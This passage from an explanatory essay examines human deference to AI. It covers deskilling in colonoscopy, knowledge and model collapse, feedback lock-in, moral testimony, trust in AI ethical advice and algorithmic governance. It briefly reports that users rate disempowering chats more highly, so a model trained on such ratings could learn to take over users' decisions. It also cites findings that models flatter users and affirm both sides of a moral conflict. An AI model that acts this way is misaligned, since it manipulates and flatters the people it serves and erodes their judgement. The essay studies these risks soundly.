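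Diversity is therefore most useful when someone combines the answers, as in a jury or a forecasting tournament. It can also be worth the extra mistakes when people's choices determine what anyone will learn, as in the clinics, or when many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread out. If one bank misjudges its risks, the others can absorb its customers, but if they all use the same faulty model, none may be left to do so. On matters of taste, such as metaphors, people can differ without anyone being wrong. When none of this applies, as with the 101 patients at breakfast, asking people to judge for themselves leaves more of them mistaken.

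Groups can sometimes avoid the trade. The 101 voters could write down their answers before consulting the machine, then count those answers and the machine's as separate votes. Under the best weighting rule, a machine that is right 90% of the time should get about two and a half times the weight of a person who is right 70% of the time, so three independent voters who agree should outweigh it.

Not everyone has to stay independent, since 20 of the 101 could follow the machine without making the majority much less reliable. One independent checker may be enough when a mistake is obvious once pointed out, like a wrong sign in a proof. But a lone doctor who weighs uncertain evidence about a drug differently from the machine may be right and still persuade nobody, so a group needs more people who have formed their own view on questions like that.

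## What is lost when people stop judging for themselves?

A group can keep some independent views only if its members can still form them. A nurse who has looked up every drug on a chatbot for ten years may no longer have an opinion worth writing down before she asks it, or the skill to check its answers. Society may also produce less of the new knowledge that AI learns from. Some people also think that judging for oneself has a value that good results can't replace.

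### Does the skill fade?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study comparing doctors' unaided work at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies they did in the three months before, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. At that rate, they would miss an adenoma in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients.

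A fall this large would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.0089), but the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random. The patients may have differed, for instance if doctors tended to use AI on those they thought were at higher risk. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

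| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of the gain mostly because the doctors with the lowest initial rates did few colonoscopies in the last period.

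This doesn't refute the Polish study. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI also hadn't helped them find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it much. The doctors used AI for an average of only about 130 colonoscopies each, so the trial can't show what happens over a whole career.

Evidence about learning outside medicine is harder to interpret. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote with ChatGPT were worse at remembering their own arguments. That result alone doesn't show that they became worse writers, because people would also remember less of an essay if a friend had written half of it. To find out whether their writing got worse, researchers have to take the AI away and set a new task.

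*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examines how people hand over decisions, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, with Claude models rating each conversation from "none" to "severe".

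Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. Including moderate cases, the researchers found some potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them as written. A few users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

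The AI ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone over time or test what people could still do without Claude. They don't count deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS may be no worse off. The study is therefore better evidence about when people hand over personal decisions than about whether they lose the ability to make them.

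### Who pays to find things out?

Even people who keep their skills may stop using them. In 1988, Alan Rogers described a paradox about learning from others, which *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies to language models. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it out subtracts 0.2, while asking a chatbot subtracts nothing. People who find out for themselves always get 0.8. As long as the chatbot is right more than 80% of the time, asking it gives a higher average payoff, so more people ask.

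But the world changes, and the chatbot learns what is true now only from people who find it out for themselves. As fewer people do so, its accuracy falls until it reaches 80%, when nobody gains by switching. Everyone then gets 0.8, the same as if the chatbot had never existed. If 5% of answers go out of date in each round, and the chatbot repeats a random person's belief from the previous round, about 21% of people still find things out for themselves. The paradox arises because those people do all the work of learning, while everyone who asks the chatbot shares the benefit.

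*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) is more concerned with unusual knowledge than with outdated knowledge. Its model represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. People can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, or less for an AI sample with the tails cut off. What they learn becomes public knowledge. If the two samples cost the same, public knowledge converges on the truth. In the default version of the model, a 20% discount on the AI sample leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount.

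This result depends on AI leaving out the tails and on people not realising what they are missing. If AI left out everything more than one standard deviation from the average, nearly a third of a normal curve would be missing. But people in the model can pay for full samples if they know rare knowledge is valuable, and if enough of them do, they prevent the collapse. Real chatbots can also describe obscure views when asked, but the user has to know there is something to ask about.

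Acemoglu et al. describe a worse outcome, in which shared knowledge disappears completely. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how drugs interact, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as what a patient eats. Suppose a pharmacist spends an afternoon working out that grapefruit is why one man's blood pressure keeps dropping. Her work helps him and also adds a little to what every pharmacist knows, but she gets no reward for adding to that shared knowledge. If an AI system had given her accurate advice about the man, she would have saved the afternoon, but nobody would have made the discovery.

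The model repeats four steps:

1. People inherit a stock of general knowledge, *X*, which measures how precisely they can estimate something that matters to everyone.
2. They decide how much effort to put into learning about their own case. Effort pays better when *X* is large, and worse when AI already gives accurate advice about the case.
3. Their effort adds to general knowledge as a by-product.
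4. The world changes, so some general knowledge goes out of date.

The next stock of general knowledge is 1/(1/(*X* + *kE*) + Σ²), where *X* is the current stock, *E* is everyone's total effort, *k* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes.

Whether the stock can shrink to nothing depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, *ε*, which means that a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about *ε*%. When *X* is very small, the reward is proportional to √*X*, so effort is proportional to *X* raised to the power *ε*/2. The effort needed to make up for a changing world is proportional to *X*². The critical elasticity is therefore 4, above which effort falls faster than the effort needed as *X* approaches zero, and the stock can shrink to nothing.

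For example, suppose people make just enough effort to maintain a small stock, and the stock then falls to a quarter of its size. Maintaining it at that size takes only 1/16 of the earlier effort. With an elasticity of 3, people make 1/8 of their earlier effort, so the stock grows back. With an elasticity of 5, they make only 1/32, so it keeps shrinking.

When the elasticity is above 4, a community that starts with plenty of knowledge can keep it if the AI's advice about individual cases isn't too accurate, but past a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses no matter how much there was to begin with. When the elasticity is below 4, some knowledge survives, but more accurate advice still reduces it, and beyond some point further accuracy leaves people worse off in the long run.

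*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. An elasticity of four seems high, since a 10% fall in the reward for effort would then reduce effort by about 34%. Acemoglu and his co-authors themselves note that rules such as minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic. Robbins adds in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who could teach younger ones what they know.

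*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also raises the objection that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. OpenAI's checked theorems are counterexamples to that assumption in mathematics. In an extension of the model, AI produces some general knowledge, so some remains after a collapse. The other conclusions stay much the same unless AI's own data can fully replace what people learn.

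Some evidence suggests that people have begun to share less of what they know. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and his co-authors attribute the site's decline to people asking AI instead. If most of the missing questions already had answers elsewhere, the public lost little. The serious loss would be in questions that nobody had answered before.

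### When models learn from models and from their users

Developers train new models partly on web pages, some of which earlier models wrote. Suppose each model learns from a sample of 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. If a fact appears in one in 100 of the sentences the previous model writes, the sample will almost certainly include it. If it appears in only one in 500, there is a 14% chance that the sample will omit it, and no later model can recover it from those sentences. Rare knowledge therefore tends to disappear first, in what researchers call model collapse.

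Le trained a simple word-prediction program on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then on its own output. After 12 generations, the training text contained only 20% as many of the rarer words as at the start. The figure was 49% when 10% of each generation's text came fresh from the book, and 75% when 30% did. It was only 2% when Le selected output that resembled a separate set of human sentences.

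Researchers dispute how far this threatens real chatbots, partly because they make different assumptions about old data. The collapse is severe when each generation's output replaces the text before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoid collapse if developers add new text to the old, and in Le's experiment this preserved all the rarer words. This assumption seems more realistic, since developers have no need to throw away their archives. But an archive doesn't include what has changed since it was collected. Models that Le trained on 2,000 invented facts gave more outdated answers the faster the facts changed.

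Text that people write themselves may also contain less new information than it seems to. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a hypothetical writer who asks ChatGPT to list the best films of all time, then writes an article based on the list herself. AI-writing detectors would not flag the article, even though its substance came from the model.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an AI that learns its opinions from the people it advises. People keep making their own observations of some quantity and combine them with the AI's estimate. The AI bases that estimate on the people's estimates. People treat it as independent evidence even though it includes their own views, so they count the same evidence twice.

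Suppose an AI has 100 users. The AI multiplies each user's confidence by some factor below 1, and each user does the same to the AI's confidence. If both factors are 0.09, confidence that passes from the users to the AI and back is multiplied by 100 × 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81. It shrinks with each round, and the users' new observations eventually lead them to the truth. If both factors are 0.11, the result is 1.21, so the recirculated confidence grows until it outweighs anything that anyone observes, and the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer.

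The double counting causes this result. If people knew how much of the AI's estimate came from them, they could allow for it. More users would also make lock-in more likely if the discounts stayed the same, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight in a larger group.

They also looked for signs of lock-in by measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages across 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models. Over about a year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when new versions arrived, as one would expect if those versions had absorbed users' recent views and were repeating them. But when the researchers followed the most active users individually, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall. They say they aren't certain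 what caused the drops. This is weak evidence for a feedback loop, and it doesn't show that anyone is stuck with a false belief.

### Would anything be lost if the answers stayed good?

Suppose AI stays accurate, new knowledge keeps arriving, and people can still check its answers. Angjelin Hila argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that reliable answers would still displace reflective justification, because people would have less reason to work out why something is true. He thinks only people who have such justification produce knowledge, and that those who settle for correct answers become less able to fulfill their duties as professionals and citizens.

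The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out that nearly all knowledge depends on other people. The woman's pharmacist has probably never measured felodipine in anyone's blood, and few people could defend the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun against a clever opponent. If relying on others is a loss, people accepted it long before chatbots and gained a great deal in return.

Hila's account partly allows for this. It lets people who don't understand the reasons for a claim assess the reliability of its source instead, and it limits their duty to the subjects in which they are competent. So the woman can rely on her pharmacist. The more serious worry is that the pharmacist might rely on the chatbot, and so might the pharmacologists whose work the pharmacist would otherwise have consulted. Somebody has usually examined the evidence when people rely on each other, but perhaps nobody would have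 if every specialist took the chatbot's word. That is a reason for some people to keep examining the evidence on each subject, though not for everyone to do so.

Earlier technologies caused similar worries. Peterson mentions that Plato considered in the *Phaedrus* whether reading would harm memory and wisdom. He also cites Yeh Meng-te, who argued in the twelfth century that books had made scholars worse at memorising and comparing texts, which let errors spread. Yeh may have been right about those skills, but books also preserved far more than anyone could memorise.

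Deferring to a calculator is easier to justify than deferring to a chatbot. People who stop doing sums by hand may get worse at arithmetic, but calculators don't depend on people's sums, and their answers never go out of date. Anyone who doubts a calculator can also check it with a pencil or another calculator. Chatbots give advice about medicines and laws, which change, and people have to discover those changes.

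Unlike a calculator, a chatbot also answers questions on every subject. People who can't do long division can still judge whether their doctor listens to them. But if users get an answer, the objections to it and advice about which experts to trust from the same chatbot, they may not know where else to turn when they begin to doubt it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to show that replacing specialised sources with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that when a few models distribute most knowledge, the companies behind them gain influence over which issues the public thinks about.

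Sometimes the point is to judge for oneself. Someone who copies a crossword solution has the right answers but hasn't done the crossword. This doesn't apply to the woman, who wants her father to be safe and doesn't particularly want to work out a drug interaction. She may still want to choose which questions she hands over, and to be able to take them back. She can keep that autonomy while deferring a lot, but only if she has another way to get answers.

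If people know that every AI answer is right and will stay right, the worries about losing skills and losing the supply of human judgments largely disappear. Judging for oneself still has value, but that is a good reason to refuse an answer only when the person cares about working it out or needs to understand it.

### What could preserve independent judgement?

People could try to preserve their skills by doing some of their work without AI. But the fall in the Polish study appeared among doctors who were still doing some colonoscopies unaided, so if AI caused it, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it. Unaided work does let a hospital measure its doctors' skill, but this takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 800 colonoscopies from before AI arrived and another 800 from after. The Polish doctors averaged only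 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months after AI arrived, too few for any one doctor to have noticed the fall.

A nurse could also write down her judgement before seeing the chatbot's answer. This gives her practice and keeps her answer as separate evidence. But it takes some of the time the chatbot was supposed to save, and she may start writing down the first thing that comes to mind. A hospital could find out whether this works by having half its nurses, chosen at random, answer first for a year, and then testing everyone without the chatbot. Doctors doing colonoscopies can't easily answer first, because the AI marks the screen while they are looking.

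Checking answers works well in theory. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates people who learn from an AI system that learns from them. According to Le, the paradox disappears in these simulations if people can override the AI and find out for themselves after a bad answer. Suppose that in the earlier example, people can give up 0.05 to test whether an answer is right. When the chatbot is right 80% of the time, someone who tests its answers and finds out for themselves only when one fails loses 0.09 on average (0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2). That leaves 0.91, compared with 0.8 for everyone else.

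As more people test answers, the chatbot learns from better-informed users and becomes more accurate. Some people then stop testing, but everyone still ends up with about 0.94. This remedy suits computer code, which people can run to see whether it works, but the woman who asked about grapefruit has no easy and safe way to test the answer.

Using several AI systems may help too. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports that matching learners to different systems resolved Rogers' paradox in simulations. In practice, someone would have to know which system suits which learner.

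Governments could pay people to find things out. If a subsidy halves the cost of finding out in the earlier example, people will do so themselves whenever the chatbot's accuracy falls below 90%, and the share who do rises from 21% to about 47%. Even after everyone pays an equal share of the subsidy, they have about 0.85 each instead of 0.80. Public funding for drug trials works in a similar way, because patients benefit from the results without paying for a trial themselves.

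Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar derive a more drastic policy from their model. As the MIT Stone Center summarises it, governments would temporarily ban agentic AI, which in the model means AI that gives advice tailored to each person's situation. Once general knowledge had recovered, they would permanently cap the accuracy of that advice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible. The policy would also deliberately give people worse advice because of an elasticity that nobody has measured. In the same model, better sharing of what people learn always makes them better off, which supports a gentler policy. A hospital could, for example, pay the pharmacist for the time spent writing up the grapefruit case.

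AI companies may have little commercial reason to encourage independent judgement. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A model trained on such ratings could learn to take over decisions that users would later wish they had made themselves. Hospitals and schools can more easily ask people to answer before they see the AI's answer, because they don't depend on users approving of every conversation.

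## Are moral and political questions different?

A few years after asking about grapefruit, the woman asks the chatbot a harder question. Her father has fallen twice and once left the gas on, but he wants to stay in his own house. She could quit her job and move in with him, or find him a place in a care home. She asks whether choosing the care home would be wrong. The chatbot says it wouldn't be, as long as she doesn't trick him into going.

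Part of her question is factual, such as how likely he is to fall again, and she can treat it like a question about drugs. The rest is about what she owes him. When one person tells another what is right or wrong, philosophers call it moral testimony, or pure moral testimony if the speaker gives no reasons. Many people who readily defer about medicine feel there is something odd about deferring on moral questions.

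### What a verdict leaves out

Pessimists about moral testimony think that acting well takes more than doing the right thing. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong, and she treats this understanding as a set of abilities. People who understand why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, both in this case and in similar ones. People develop these abilities through practice, so they rarely gain them just by being told a verdict.

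Suppose the woman tells her father the truth about the move only because the chatbot told her to. A month later he asks whether she has sold his piano, and she has. If she understood that lying to him takes away his say in his own life, she would see that she should tell him the truth about the piano for the same reason. If she didn't understand this, she would have to ask the chatbot again.

A patient chatbot could answer every such question, but Hills also appeals to moral worth, which an act has when someone does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the correct change, one out of duty and one out of self-interest. Hills considers a third, who does so only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but in her view his act lacks moral worth, because he is responding to what he was told and not to what makes honesty right. Sarah McGrath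 likewise thinks that an act loses some of its standing if the person doesn't understand why it is right. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) quotes McGrath and then criticises her.

This objection applies even if the woman knows that the chatbot's verdict is correct, because it concerns her reasons for acting. But Hills herself suggests that someone with poor moral understanding may do better to follow good advice, just as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't try to copy a temperate person who has one. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, allows that deferring could always be less than ideal and still be what people should almost always do when finding out for themselves would be very burdensome. As *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) points out, the value of understanding doesn't show that people would understand more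 if they ignored reliable testimony.

### Refusing good advice

Sliwa argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. She gives ordinary examples: a couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to expect the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding, and a journalist asks a friend whether keeping quiet about a dangerous trip would amount to lying to her family. Nobody finds these requests disturbing, and people have good reasons to make them. They may suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgement, or know that someone else is better at recognising unfairness.

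Both reasons apply to the woman. She wants to keep her job, which gives her an interest in concluding that the care home is acceptable, and she has never made such a decision before. Sliwa adds that thinking further after getting advice can make things worse, because a biased person may talk herself out of following it.

Pessimists rely on more unusual examples, such as a man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. Sliwa agrees that something is wrong with him, but she thinks the problem is his ignorance, and that phoning is the best thing he can do given that ignorance. She also thinks that some requests for advice are really attempts to avoid responsibility. If the woman asked the chatbot only so she could tell her brother it was the AI's decision, the fault would be in her motive, and it would be the same fault if she asked a doctor for that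 reason.

In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) goes further, arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 100 people each have to decide about a parent's care. If they judge for themselves, they wrong the parent in 20 cases, and if they follow a good adviser, in 10. By refusing the advice, they would wrong ten more parents for the sake of their own autonomy. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, finds this argument especially compelling and says that refusing to defer can be "unjustified recklessness".

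But Knutzen also thinks the pessimists are partly right. A person can go on believing a fact about Arctic foxes for 20 years just because a friend told her. It is more disappointing if, after 20 years, her friend's word is still her only reason for thinking it wrong to hunt them to extinction. On this view, how people sustain their moral beliefs matters more than how they first acquire them. If the hospital needs an answer by morning, the woman can follow the chatbot's advice tonight and think about it later. Knutzen makes allowances for people who lack the time or the ability to do that, and someone nursing a parent may have more important things to do.

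This seems the right verdict on her case, provided that the chatbot is a better judge than she is. It also points to a risk peculiar to chatbots. A friend gives advice occasionally, but a chatbot is available for every later question, so the woman may never do the thinking she put off. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, raise a similar worry about deskilling and look for ways artificial advisers could improve people's own moral motivation.

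### Is the chatbot a better judge?

Enoch's argument applies only if the person deferring reasonably believes that the adviser is more reliable than they are. For drug interactions, the woman could base that belief on the adviser's track record. McGrath objects that nobody has independent access to the moral facts, so people can check an adviser's moral answers only by relying on their own moral reasoning.

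Sliwa replies that the woman can't independently check her own answers either, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer her own judgement. That is a good reply to someone who wants to trust herself, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot is more accurate, and the case for deferring to it about drugs depended on such evidence. Sliwa thinks we can get this evidence in other ways, such as by hearing an adviser give reasonable answers to related questions. The woman could ask about cases in which she is already sure, such as whether she may spend her father's savings on a holiday. This would expose a terrible adviser, but it is much weaker evidence that the chatbot does better than she does where she is unsure.

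A chatbot also lacks some of a friend's advantages. The friend is useful partly because she doesn't share the woman's interest in the answer, whereas a chatbot may adopt whichever side the woman's wording suggests. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites tests by Cheng and colleagues in which models tended to protect users' good opinion of themselves and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. If the woman and her brother each described their quarrel over their father, the chatbot might tell both of them that they were right.

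Sliwa herself rejects testimony on controversial questions, moral or not. If experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner can't settle it by asking one of them, because another would have said the opposite. *Recognition Without Authorization* also cites Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found that models often disagreed with one another about everyday dilemmas. So the answer about the care home may depend on which chatbot the woman uses.

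### What would a model from 1700 have advised?

Majorities become more reliable as they grow only if people tend to be right and don't all make the same mistakes. Both conditions have failed badly on moral questions. In 1700, most Europeans who wrote about slavery accepted it. They had learned from the same scriptures, laws and customs, so a larger sample of them would have been no more likely to reach the right answer.

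Events did not correct them either. When doctors are wrong about a drug, patients fall ill and somebody may notice. A merchant who wrongly believed that he could own people saw no such sign, because the people who suffered from his mistake did not keep the accounts. They also wrote hardly any of the text that survives from the period. The philosopher John Dewey observed that "the man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches", but a model can learn about such harm only if the people who suffered it left a record.

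If a merchant had asked a model trained only on text written up to 1700 whether to buy a share in a slaving voyage, the model would probably have discussed the price and the risk of shipwreck. If its developers had hired raters in London at the time, the raters would probably have preferred that answer to one that condemned the slave trade.

A defender of the model could reply that it would also have read the dissenters. In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery that appealed to the golden rule. In 1700, Samuel Sewall, a judge in Boston, argued in a pamphlet that all people, as children of Adam, have an equal right to liberty. Most of their readers already accepted the golden rule and the story of Adam. A model that reasoned from these beliefs, rather than just counting opinions, could have concluded that slavery was wrong.

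However, a contradiction doesn't show which belief to give up. Suppose that 98% of writers accept the golden rule, 90% accept slavery, and 60% accept that the rule protects everyone equally. These beliefs can't all be true if nobody would wish to be enslaved. A model that dropped the least popular belief would still accept slavery and would no longer apply the golden rule to everyone equally. John Saffin did something similar in 1701 when he answered Sewall by arguing that God had placed people in different ranks.

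To agree with Sewall, the model would have had to identify his argument as the better one, using standards it had learned from the same text. That isn't impossible, since the men in Germantown had learned their standards from the same culture. But the model's users couldn't have relied on majority agreement to check its answer, and most would have thought a correct answer was wrong. People today are in the same position with whatever their descendants will condemn.

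Pooling has a different problem when people disagree because they value different things. At Plymouth, guesses that were too high cancelled out guesses that were too low. But suppose half of a population thinks an adult daughter should give up work entirely to care for her father when he needs it, and the other half thinks she owes him no more than regular visits. The midpoint is that she should work part-time, which neither half believes. If the two halves have different values, nothing guarantees that the truth lies between their views, and the earlier results about pooling rules show that no way of combining them is neutral.

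Developers could avoid averaging by choosing one adviser. MedEthEx, an early program for medical dilemmas, learned from the judgements of a single professional ethicist. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, it couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so it could at best approximate what that ethicist would say.

Current methods don't reliably produce the average view either. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared models with people on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. On a scale where 0 means no preference, people favoured those obeying the law by 0.4, and most GPT-4o models by 0.8. But the models favoured the young by only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people, so they weren't simply exaggerating the majority's preferences.

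### Can people recognise good moral advice?

Several studies have compared AI moral advice with a professional's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas and rated GPT-4o's as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The difference in nuance was not significant.

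Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, improved on this design. Some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, so they tested the older GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas published after its release. They also recruited MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy, because ordinary raters might miss subtle flaws. The raters, who didn't know the source of the advice, found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The expert panel picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 experts made these choices, too few to rule out a clear preference for either source.

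In a larger experiment, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6% of people wanted a human adviser before seeing any advice. After reading both answers, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled, and 46.3% did when they were not.

These studies are good evidence that people like the advice, but it is harder to show that the advice is good. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared GPT-4's moral evaluations with those of university students and rated GPT-4's more highly. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that the difference came from the writing style. Style is less likely to explain the newer study's results with Appiah's column, because Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of his replies to imitate.

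Even with identical styles, raters can only judge advice by their own moral views. A panel of 900 Londoners in 1700 would probably have rated a careful defence of slavery as more moral and thoughtful than Sewall's pamphlet. An expert should sometimes tell people things they find wrong at first, but doing so lowers the expert's rating. For instance, the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people trust AI advisers less when the advice is typically utilitarian, meaning that it aims at the greatest total benefit. This shows what people are comfortable with, but utilitarians would say it is no evidence of who is right.

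People may also follow AI moral advice with little regard for its quality, which is worrying. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies, mostly on everyday choices between one's own interests and other people's. Participants considered human advisers more trustworthy but found AI advice equally persuasive. In the second study, the chatbot first gave either sensible or irrelevant advice, which made no difference to how much it persuaded people later. In the third, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with none, though absurd reasons may have made a recommendation less persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found that ChatGPT influenced people whether or not it gave an argument.

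People in these experiments therefore seem to have rejected obvious nonsense but otherwise accepted the verdict, without a track record that would justify deferring to it. This also weakens the reply to Hills that a chatbot can supply reasons along with its verdicts, because people gain no understanding from reasons they don't use. However, the participants had little at stake, and the woman might read the chatbot's reasons more carefully when the decision is about her father.

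### Words that institutions leave open

Suppose the hospital asks a chatbot whether going home would be in the father's "best interests". The phrase could refer to his safety, his happiness, or the life he would choose. Relatives, doctors and judges argue about which should count for most, and the law leaves them room to do so. If the chatbot answers that a care home is in his best interests because he would fall less often there, its answer puts safety first, and nobody notices that his happiness or his own wishes could have come first instead.

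*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes ambiguity collapse, which happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about what the term should mean. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

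Courts and officials often settle what words mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ from them because huge numbers of people use the same models, users often treat a polished answer as final, and nobody can appeal it. A judge who defines "best interests" has to sign a ruling and give reasons, and a higher court can overturn it. When a chatbot defines the term, much of the power to decide what it means passes to the company that trained the chatbot, and later uses of its answers may entrench the definition.

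People may also lose the chance to work out what they value. Gur-Arieh and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Nguyen. Before one ranking of American law schools became dominant, applicants had to compare the schools' different aims, and so worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards they could look up the top-ranked school. A daughter who asks an AI for the best care home may likewise skip working out what she wants from one.

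Vague words can help groups cooperate too. Two parties may both vote for a law that promises "decent" care because each can interpret the word in its own way. A program that scores care homes needs a single definition, and choosing one may break up the coalition.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues classify the risks and give examples, but they don't measure how often the harm occurs, and they accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful. Leaving a term open also has drawbacks, since officials can use a vague rule to treat similar people differently. A chatbot could also list the possible meanings and ask which one the hospital intends. But if a term has several legitimate meanings, no single answer is the right one, so the problem remains even if we assume the chatbot's answers are good.

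### Does knowing better give anyone the right to decide?

Suppose now that the chatbot is right that the father would be better off in the home, and everyone knows it. He has good reason to go, but he is still entitled to refuse. Neither the chatbot nor a neighbour who specialises in elderly care gains a right to move him. If he became unable to decide, the law would give the decision to a particular person or court, not to whoever knew most.

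In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people should rule others because they know better. The argument for deference concluded that people should believe the better judge, but a further premise is needed to show that they must obey that judge. Estlund thinks political power has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among the people it binds. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, or suspect them of undetected biases, so rule by the wise fails his test even if some people really are wiser.

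Estlund argues that accuracy matters too, because if only fairness did, people should be as happy to settle political questions by tossing a coin as by voting. He thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democracy tends to decide better than chance, and that they keep this authority even when they are wrong. A machine might tend to decide better still, but voters would first have to agree on what counts as deciding well, and they disagree about that on questions like how much the young should pay for the care of the old. Sean Ingham argues that if a democratic procedure had a 99% chance of being right, its verdict would be such strong evidence that deep political disputes would have to end almost at once. It seems more likely that the losers would doubt that the procedure was so reliable.

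John Danaher extended Estlund's argument to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. He worries that public bodies will adopt algorithmic systems because they work well, and that citizens will then be less able to understand public decisions or take part in them. He considers ways of resisting or adapting to this and doubts that any would fully succeed.

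For example, suppose a council has 40 subsidised places in care homes and a program ranks the applicants by need. The father comes 41st. Officials can tell him that the program predicts need better than their social workers did, but not why he came below the person in 40th place. John Rawls and other philosophers hold that people who exercise political power over others owe them reasons they could reasonably accept. The program's success rate is a relevant reason, but the father can't use it to show that the program overlooked the gas, or to argue that the council should have defined need differently.

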